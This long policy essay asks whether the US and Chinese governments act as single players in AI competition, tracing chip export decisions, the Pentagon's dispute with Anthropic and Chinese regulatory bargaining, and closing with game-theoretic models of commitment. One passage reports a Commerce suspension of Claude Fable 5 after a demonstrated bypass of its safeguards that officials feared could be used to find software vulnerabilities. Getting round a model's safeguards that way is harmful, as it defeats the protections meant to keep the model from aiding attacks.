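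The Pentagon put the Chinese technology company Tencent on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. When Tencent applied under the new standard, Commerce still approved 150,000 chips for it, according to licensing data reported in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The Pentagon's list restricts what the Pentagon buys, while a separate Commerce list governs exports, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), so the approval does not prove that Defense objected and lost.

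Nvidia helped shape the conditions on its own licences. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays a Semafor investigation, describes a January call between more than a dozen officials and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Teter told them he was in a meeting with President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said, "He wants this to go fast." The officials wanted sellers to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips, but Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands.

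Nvidia also asked the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance for edits to the draft conditions and passed on their views, according to a congressional summary of Teter's testimony reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of their suggestions. BIS says it routinely discusses conditions with companies and that State, Defense, Energy and Commerce all sign off on the final version. But an official who gets a call from the president's meeting has good reason to expect to lose an appeal, so a dispute may end before it reaches the formal procedure.

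Congress does not vote on individual export licences, but it can publish data about them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did so in November 2026 under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, has proposed a law that would let Congress block such exports.

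### The 2022 controls and the AI Diffusion rule

Each change in chip policy has at least three possible explanations: the national strategy changed, agencies bargained, or a company or official persuaded the president. Bargaining is a convincing explanation only if the decision fits particular agencies' interests better than it fits one coherent national goal.

The export controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022 are most consistent with a change of strategy. Biden's staff spent two years preparing them, according to The Wire China (2025), and he had approved them by early 2022. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible over China in the most advanced chips and in AI. The controls threatened Nvidia's sales and needed allies' cooperation, so neither corporate lobbying nor Commerce's interest in exports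 explains them.

An October 2023 export control rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether the ban covered renting out their computing power. Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours then began supplying computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

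On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world and limited how much computing power many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, when it issued a replacement.

A new president with different aims can explain why the rule was dropped, but not why it took 18 months to replace. One possible reason, given in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, is that having no new rule gave Trump more freedom in trade talks with China, which were a priority for Bessent. A critic quoted in the article blamed "Silicon Valley tech giants" for "demanding a veto". BIS was also short of staff because many senior officials had left in February 2025, including the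 country's most experienced export control specialist. Understaffing can delay a new rule for months even if nobody has lobbied or bargained for the delay.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the controls. Pressure to ban it grew in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had used H20s, released a chatbot that rivalled American ones. Senators from both parties asked for a ban the following month.

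In early April, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025), citing two anonymous sources, reported on 9 April that the White House had put its planned H20 restrictions on hold. But according to The Diplomat's *The US Flip-flop Over H20 Chip Restrictions*, the administration told Nvidia that same day that it would need licences to sell H20s in China. If Huang had persuaded the president, the effect did not last. The restriction fits a national strategy of responding to DeepSeek's progress.

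In July, the administration reversed the restriction. Axios (2025) reported that Huang met Trump in the same week that Nvidia announced it would get its licences. Lutnick linked the decision to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, according to The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*.

Secretaries Lutnick and Bessent both described the H20 restrictions as a "negotiating chip". Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) pointed out in a letter that this contradicted sworn testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who said the bureau based its controls on national security and foreign policy. The secretaries' description fits a single government that used the ban to get a better trade deal. But if Kessler accurately described his bureau's reasons, BIS imposed the ban as a security measure and the cabinet then traded it away.

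Trump also required Nvidia to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales. The payment does not make the chips less useful to China's military, so the security argument cannot explain the requirement. A government bargaining over money might have asked for the payment, but so might a president who wanted to show voters a gain.

### From Blackwell to the H200

In October 2025, Trump planned to talk to the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, about Huang's request to sell Nvidia's new Blackwell chips to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials warned him against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder. TipRanks adds that the opponents included Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Trump said afterwards that the subject had not come up.

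The White House was also resisting Congress. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that in November officials were calling lawmakers to oppose a bill that would have made chip companies fill American orders before exporting to countries such as China. Amazon and Microsoft, which need large numbers of chips, had welcomed changes to the bill. The companies were as divided as the government, so the phrase "industry pressure" would hide which companies wanted what.

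On 3 December, Huang met Trump and Republican senators. According to Fortune (2025), he said China would not accept degraded chips. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 was older than Blackwell but far more powerful than the H20.

White House officials presented the decision as a change of strategy. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports their plan to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the most advanced chips, so that the buyers would remain "hooked" on American technology and Chinese competitors such as Huawei would lose sales. A government with this goal would sell older chips, hold back newer ones and limit quantities, and the administration did all three. BIS also refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million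 chips for data centres in South-East Asia.

The decision is also consistent with Huang having persuaded the president, since he had long argued that selling chips to China would weaken Chinese chip makers. Both explanations could be true, because a lobbyist can succeed by giving the government a new strategy. Evidence that officials had worked out the 18-month plan before Huang asked for the sales would favour the official account.

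Agency bargaining is a weaker explanation for the H200 decision, although the agencies were clearly not acting together. Hours before Trump announced it, the Justice Department publicised a crackdown on people smuggling the same chips to China. A letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2025) notes that the department also warned that weak enforcement would gravely endanger national security. A government can consistently license some sales and prosecute illegal ones, but here the president relaxed the controls just after the department had given that warning.

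Few chips reached China at first. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that about ten companies had approval by May 2026, but that Nvidia had not delivered anything, partly because Beijing had discouraged purchases. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been very few deliveries. Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them. Nvidia has not explained why or said whether it will resume.

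### Three approvals and one rule

The strongest evidence of agency conflict comes from the attempt to tighten the controls again in 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?* relays an Axios report based on six anonymous sources. The sources said that Trump had approved action in May, August and November against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted each time.

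On 5 November, Bessent pressed Lutnick at a meeting in the White House Situation Room, with support from Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The group then went to see Trump, who called Elon Musk before telling them to go ahead. Lutnick warned that this would start a trade war with China and afterwards offered to "develop some options and come back". The Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted him.

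Ten days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to AI chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. The press release is better evidence than anonymous accounts from Lutnick's opponents because it is an official document.

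Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 H200s provide. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient's parent company is American. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to let it control remote access. Congress has not passed one, so a court may have to decide whether the rule is valid.

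The delay nearly meets the test for a bureaucratic explanation. If the sources are right, three approvals made the president's aim clear, and the months of inaction suited the exporters that Commerce deals with. But the same sources said that Lutnick had met Trump privately to try to change his mind, so Trump himself may have wavered. Lutnick also warned of a trade war, so he may have been pursuing the national interest as he saw it.

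A scandal may have helped to end the delay. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, and Huang had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Some officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, three days before BIS announced the rule. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied for him. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. Trump could therefore approve a tighter rule and still want Nvidia to keep Huang, who had argued for looser rules.

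The officials' positions would have been hard to predict from their jobs. Lutnick opposed selling Blackwell chips in 2025 and resisted tighter controls in 2026. Bessent had called the H20 restrictions a negotiating chip, but a year later he was leading the effort to tighten them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, a leading American AI company, would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

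Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation in March and ruled against the government in August. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She relied partly on an internal Pentagon memo that cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level.

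Lin also found the government's behaviour inconsistent. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. The government also kept talking to Anthropic about its new Mythos model. These actions do not fit a sincere fear of sabotage, but they do not prove that the government was divided. A single actor might have threatened first to compel Anthropic and then to exclude it, to show other suppliers the consequences of refusing.

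Other officials' treatment of the company is better evidence of division. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen communication with Anthropic. A source told Axios that people saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth.

The courts then reached different results under different laws. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. It had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but held that the law before it depended on what Anthropic did, not on its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while the rest of the government can still buy it.

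### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using that model and the closely related Mythos 5. Commerce feared that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, whereas the Pentagon had objected that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude were too strict. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign staff at Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

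According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access*, the company replied that the demonstration of the bypass had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

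Amazon had warned Bessent before the order. Its concern is more credible because, as a large shareholder in Anthropic, it had a financial reason to keep quiet. The order also helped Lutnick, who had been out of favour, regain influence in the White House, but that does not show that he made the decision for that reason.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that the review had ensured "alignment across the US Government". A unified government with new information about a security flaw might also have suspended a model and then released it. But Commerce's leaders were reportedly resisting action against suspected chip smuggling to China at about the same time, which is harder to attribute to a single strategy.

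### Voluntary promises and binding laws

The federal government's approach to AI companies remained inconsistent in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, according to the Associated Press. The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had signed the accord. In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

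A single government could combine voluntary promises with investigations, much as a tax authority encourages honest returns and still audits people. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 bind AI developers whether or not they have signed the accord. These state laws are harder to fit into one national plan because the White House has tried to override them.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban never became law. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote a lobbyist who argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country in its race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that such claims persist because they suit companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, some American rhetoric about the race is aimed at other Americans,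 and a Chinese official could mistake an argument about state laws for a statement of strategy.

### Reading American intentions from abroad

Public statements about AI are a poor guide to what the United States government will do. Arbel and Tokson quote Trump's AI Action Plan, Hegseth, the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, all warning against falling behind or calling for speed. A foreign observer who heard only these statements would probably conclude that the United States was united. In the example race, they would suggest a low loss value. But officials used the same goal of American leadership to justify both selling H200s to China and restricting them.

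Actions that survived changes of personnel are more informative. Both administrations kept Nvidia's most advanced chips from Chinese buyers, even when Huang had Trump's attention. An observer could reasonably infer that the United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI, but not how much risk of disaster American leaders would accept to stay ahead. A cautious government might also want a lead, to give itself time for safety work.

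A Chinese leader should give a president's decision less weight than a published rule, and a rule less weight than evidence that officials are enforcing it. Suppose her loss value in the example race is 60, so she will be Careful only if she thinks the United States is more than 58 per cent likely to be Careful too. If she thinks the president is 80 per cent likely to order restraint and his officials are 70 per cent likely to carry out the order, the chance of American restraint is only 56 per cent, and she goes Fast. If she thought the president was still 80 per cent likely to give the order but his officials were 75 per cent likely to carry it out, the chance would be 60 per cent, and she would be Careful.

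## Is China a single player in AI?

Many specialists on China's domestic politics disagree that the country fits the unitary assumption better than the United States does, even though it has one ruling party and one dominant leader, Xi Jinping. In an interview with CKGSB, a Chinese business school, one scholar described a "massive gap" between these specialists, who have written about a divided party-state since the late 1980s, and scholars of international relations, who picture a more cohesive China.

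### Fragmented authoritarianism

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy policy for their 1988 book *Policy Making in China*. They found that ministries, provinces and party bodies below the top leaders had overlapping authority. One body cannot give a binding order to another of the same rank, and a province ranks as high as a ministry. Officials who need each other's help therefore have to bargain or ask a superior to decide. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism. According to the publisher's summary of *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism*, it implies that agencies may not carry out a policy unless it serves their interests.

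Lieberthal and David Lampton tested the idea on other policies in a 1992 collection, which found less bargaining in some areas, such as the military, than in economic policy. Mertha's *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009) argued that the rules of the process had stayed the same but more people could now take part, including officials on the margins, non-governmental organisations and journalists.

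If several bodies can each block a change, the government is like the groups with vetoes that Gibbard described, and it often has no clear preference between the options.

### Centralisation under Xi

Other scholars think this picture is out of date. The Japan Forum on International Relations notes that some want to replace the model altogether because of Xi's reforms. In March 2023, the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Asia Society places just below the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership. IGCC (2025), a report from a University of California research institute, describes the commission as part of Xi's growing "command and control" over science. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence is a top priority within this more centralised system.

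The commission's head is Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, reads his appointment as a sign that Xi is delegating more power. According to Asia Society, the executive vice-premier also runs the office of a second commission, chaired by Xi, that links civilian technology to the military. A trusted deputy with both jobs can settle disputes that ministries of equal rank can't settle among themselves.

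Priority-setting is the most centralised part of China's AI policy. In 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the state media summary, which reports that Xi called for self-reliance, better Chinese chips and software, and monitoring of AI's risks. Ministries, provinces and companies have since used the first two goals to justify very different projects, but none has openly opposed those goals.

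Some of China's national priorities begin at the local level. "AI+", the policy of spreading AI through the whole economy, appeared in central plans only after almost a decade of local experiments, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*.

Xi also leaves most details to others. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, finds that he sets the general direction and is the backstop for decisions, but does not appear to help write particular AI rules. He is like the boss in Jo's model, who can overrule a subordinate but has to spend time and effort to do it.

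### Agencies, localities and companies

The table lists the main participants. The last column is partly an inference from each one's job.

| Participant | Part in AI | What it is judged on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates AI services that the public uses | Keeping unwelcome content from spreading |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards | Output and self-reliance of Chinese industry |
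| Ministry of Science and Technology | Supports research | Scientific progress |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and large investments | Growth without waste |
| Military | Develops and buys military AI | Readiness for war |
| Provinces and cities | Build computing centres and attract companies | Local growth, investment and jobs |
| State funds | Invest in favoured industries | National goals and the safety of public money |
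| DeepSeek | Trains models | How good its models are |
| Alibaba | Trains models, rents out computing power and designs chips | Profit |
| Huawei | Makes AI chips and systems | Sales of Chinese alternatives to Nvidia |

The leading agency has changed over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names the science ministry as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, when central and local governments were trying to speed up AI development and regulated it very little. The CAC then took the lead in writing rules. The NDRC has funding as well as plans, and The Wire China reports that it announced a state fund of 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion.

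Companies disagree too. Import limits on American chips help Huawei sell its own chips but make it harder for DeepSeek to train models. Alibaba both designs and buys chips, so the limits help one part of the company and hurt another.

### How one rule changed

China's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what an app shows each user, began as an attempt to control news. In December 2016, the founder of ByteDance told a magazine that his news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, rebutted him that month and attacked recommendation algorithms in three articles in September 2017.

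Two regulators then competed to punish ByteDance. In April 2018, the CAC and the broadcasting regulator each summoned the company's representatives. The CAC had app stores block Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. Divided authority made the state harsher in this case, because each agency had a reason to show that it was in charge.

In early 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to study the technology. The alliance's committee, under an MIIT think tank, drafted technical requirements and a pledge for companies to sign. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of legal priorities for the next five years. Sheehan considers this a success for the CAC, which had made itself the main regulator of both.

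People outside the government added a concern about workers. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights to arrive on time. The article drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The CAC's draft rule, published in August 2021, included protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason for these protections.

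Three more agencies signed the final version, which followed in December 2021. One was the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority, and the final text added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the agency most likely asked for the ban in return for signing.

Tencent helped shape the next rule. Officials had planned to regulate "deepfakes", but in 2020 Tencent's research institute argued for the more neutral term "deep synthesis", which covered many harmless uses. The CAC adopted the term and its wider scope in its January 2022 draft. If Tencent wanted lighter regulation, it only partly succeeded, because the rule was milder but applied to more of its products.

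The rule on generative AI, which covers chatbots, moved much faster. The CAC published a strict draft on its own in April 2023. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) list seven agencies that issued the final version that July, including the NDRC and the science ministry. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) interprets the role of these two as a sign that innovation now mattered more. The final rule dropped several of the draft's demands and exempted developers who did not offer their service to the public in mainland China.

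A single government that had decided to put growth first would also have softened the draft, so the change does not show that the growth agencies defeated the censors. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, point out that the rule appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged large technology companies. The antitrust clause is just as ambiguous, because Xi was already campaigning to narrow the wealth gap and restrain large companies. Both changes fit particular agencies' interests, but a coherent national goal predicts them too, so neither passes the test for a bureaucratic explanation.

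The history is more useful for judging how fast China can act. The algorithm rule took effect more than four years after the *People's Daily* articles. The generative AI rule went from draft to enforcement in four months, because the CAC could build on existing rules and the country's leaders were paying attention.

### Too many computing centres

Local governments can follow a national priority enthusiastically and still defeat its purpose. TechRadar, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chinese investors and officials announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. Chinese publications reported that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle. A later TechRadar article, *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market*, says that many centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. These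 figures are rough, and demand has grown greatly since.

A city can gain from a data centre that the country does not need. Suppose a centre costs 100, brings investment and jobs worth 40, and then stands idle. If the city pays 30 and central funds and state banks pay the rest, the city gains 10 and the country loses 60. A project manager quoted in Malay Mail (2025) said local governments and investors built without considering the market because they expected the state and its companies to be the customers.

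The NDRC has tried to stop this. In 2025, it reviewed data centres nationwide, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from small computing projects. Developers cancelled more than 100 projects, according to Brandsit's *A boom that has spun out of control*. That August, Fortune (2025) reported that Beijing had again warned against disorderly competition in AI.

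Local officials found ways round the limits. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), relaying an investigation by the state news agency Xinhua, describes two. Some governments get private companies to build a centre, lease it and recruit other businesses to the area, so that officially the government has built nothing. Others have a state-owned company buy the servers instead of a whole centre. The head of one such company said that this "allows us to circumvent regulatory guidance". In July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported rumours of another set of limits.

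Beijing also encourages the construction of data centres. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) reports that it has planned since January 2025 for about 2 trillion yuan of investment in data infrastructure over five years. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least 80 per cent of the chips in a national network of data centres would be Chinese. Wanting more capacity is compatible with wanting fewer badly planned centres. The failure is in execution, and it matters for race models that measure a country's capability by its total computing power, because a lab that needs one large cluster to train a model cannot easily use chips spread across dozens of small centres in different provinces.

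### Nvidia's H20 and H200

These interests conflict directly in Chinese decisions on Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies want the chips because domestic ones are scarce and less capable. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an analyst's estimate that Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. It also reports that SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. But Huawei loses customers when companies buy from Nvidia instead.

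In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. When Washington allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, Beijing imposed its own limits. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were approved in early 2026 to buy more than 400,000 H200s, but *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that very few had arrived by mid-July.

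That month, Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought it wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training models while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly told companies they could buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training and should favor Chinese chips for running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

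By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October had covered that many chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the market price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or it had recorded them elsewhere, or the sources' figure is too high.

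Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China, and the American rule on remote access threatens the overseas data centres that supply about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. As of late November 2026, there was no report that Beijing had released the chips in Hong Kong.

A single player could have made all these choices. If it wanted strong models soon and an independent chip industry later, it would import some chips for training, where Chinese chips lag furthest behind, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. A bargain between technology companies and industrial planners could also have divided the market this way. No public evidence shows which agency held up the imports or whether another objected, so the single-player explanation is simpler.

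Treating China as a single player works less well for what happened after the decisions. Some H200s entered China through intermediaries, and by the end of October a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing could limit official imports, but it could not stop companies from wanting the chips or looking for other ways to get them.

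Now that companies may lose computing power abroad, Chinese leaders who cared most about catching up with American labs would let any chips in Hong Kong into the mainland. If they keep the chips out, they probably care more about self-reliance than speed.

### Could Beijing enforce a slowdown?

Chinese regulators have shown that they can control what companies release. The algorithm rule created a registry, which at first only collected information. In 2023, regulators began withholding acceptance of a chatbot until it satisfied them. Sheehan describes a draft standard from that October that would require more than 90 per cent of a model's answers on sensitive topics such as politics and race to be acceptable.

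These controls are mainly about content, which is what the CAC is judged on, so they are weaker evidence that China could enforce a limit on how powerful a model may be. The CAC has limited technical expertise of its own, and the 2023 rule does not cover a model that a lab trains but does not offer to the public. Anyone can test a chatbot's answers, but to enforce a limit on power, inspectors would have to find secret training runs, perhaps in a data centre where the local government wants the lab to succeed.

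Suppose an American president in the example race has a loss value of 60, so he needs to be about 58 per cent sure of Chinese restraint to choose Careful. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Xi will order restraint, which would be enough if China were one player. But suppose several companies could build the system, each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying the order, and a single company that disobeyed would put China in the race. With six companies, the chance of Chinese restraint is 0.8 × 0.95⁶, or about 59 per cent, and the president chooses Careful. With seven, it is about 56 per cent, and he chooses Fast.

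China has at least seven companies that train advanced models: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Z.ai. The calculation assumes that they decide independently. That assumption is pessimistic if one regulator oversees them all.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know little about how China makes these decisions. For more than a year after the party set up its science and technology commission, they did not know who led it. The CAC may consult over a hundred experts on one rule without publishing their names, and Sheehan had to use the address for public comments to infer which of its bureaus drafted each rule. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, a Shanghai investor wrote that Chinese AI models were facing their "darkest hour" because of the latest American restrictions, and the post spread widely in the industry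 before it disappeared.

This secrecy makes China look more united than it may be. In Washington, officials who lose an argument often tell reporters about it, as several did over chip exports. Chinese officials run much greater risks by doing so, so the lack of such stories is weak evidence that they agree.

Almost everything known about bargaining over Chinese AI policy comes from consumer technology and local investment, where the party allows some public discussion. Decisions about military AI or a race to superintelligence would be more secret and would probably get more of Xi's attention. He might make them alone, in which case a one-player model would fit them better than it fits the rule on delivery apps.

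## Can an AI commitment outlast the leader who made it?

A promise to slow down AI development can fail because the leader who made it changes course, or because someone else takes over.

In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the first problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but will not be the best one to carry out when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected happens and the planner's goals stay the same. Suppose two governments with a loss value (L) of 20 are in the example race. Each would like to promise to be Careful, because they get 60 each if both are Careful, instead of 48. But once one has committed, the other gets 68 by going Fast.

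A new leader can break a promise that the previous leader would always have kept. A president with an L of 90 doesn't want to go Fast, so she will keep the promise without being threatened. If her successor has an L of 20, he will want to abandon it as soon as he takes office.

Leaders also change course when circumstances change. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while the chief executive who had made it was still in charge, so a change of leader cannot explain that reversal.

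### How much turnover an agreement can survive

Suppose the two governments run the example race once for each generation of AI systems, and a disaster spoils only the round in which it happens. They agree to be Careful until one of them goes Fast, after which both will go Fast forever. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about the future. If δ is 0.6, 10 points in the next round are worth 6 points now.

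If both sides race, each gets 48 per round. Mutual restraint gives each side 12 more than that in every round, while cheating gives the cheater 20 more than that, but only once. Permanent restraint therefore adds 12 + 12δ + 12δ² + … = 12/(1 − δ), which is at least 20 when δ is at least 0.4. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, give the general condition as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual racing.

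Now suppose that after each round there is a probability q that a new leader abandons the agreement, and both sides race from then on. The agreement reaches the next round with probability 1 − q, so the next round's 12 points are worth 12δ(1 − q) today. The round after that is worth 12δ²(1 − q)², and so on. Including this round's 12 points, the total is 12/(1 − δ(1 − q)), so restraint holds only if δ(1 − q) is at least 0.4.

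With a δ of 0.6, restraint holds only if q is at most one third. If q is 0.3, restraint is worth 20.7 and cheating is worth 20. If q is 0.4, restraint is worth only 18.8, so both governments race even though neither has changed its leader yet.

Elections concentrate the risk at particular moments. Suppose each round lasts a year, δ is still 0.6, and the agreement can collapse only when a new presidential term begins, every four years. The temptation to race is strongest in the last year of a term. Restraint is still worthwhile then if the chance of collapse at each handover is below about 52 per cent. Above that, both sides would race in the last year. Foreseeing this, they would have no reason to hold back in the third year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement would fail from the start.

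### What a new leader changes

Turnover can also help cooperation. In the model of McGillivray and Smith, each government refuses to cooperate with a foreign leader who has cheated, but makes a fresh start with her successor. Citizens can therefore restore cooperation by replacing her. In the example race with a δ of 0.6, restored cooperation is worth 18 points to them, so they replace a cheater if removing her loses them no more than 18 points.

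A leader who wants to keep her job then has another reason not to cheat. If holding office is worth Ψ points to her per round, she keeps the agreement when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − R + Ψ). If Ψ is 32, the minimum δ falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

McGillivray and Smith give Jordan's relations with the Gulf states as an example of a fresh start. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. After he died in 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

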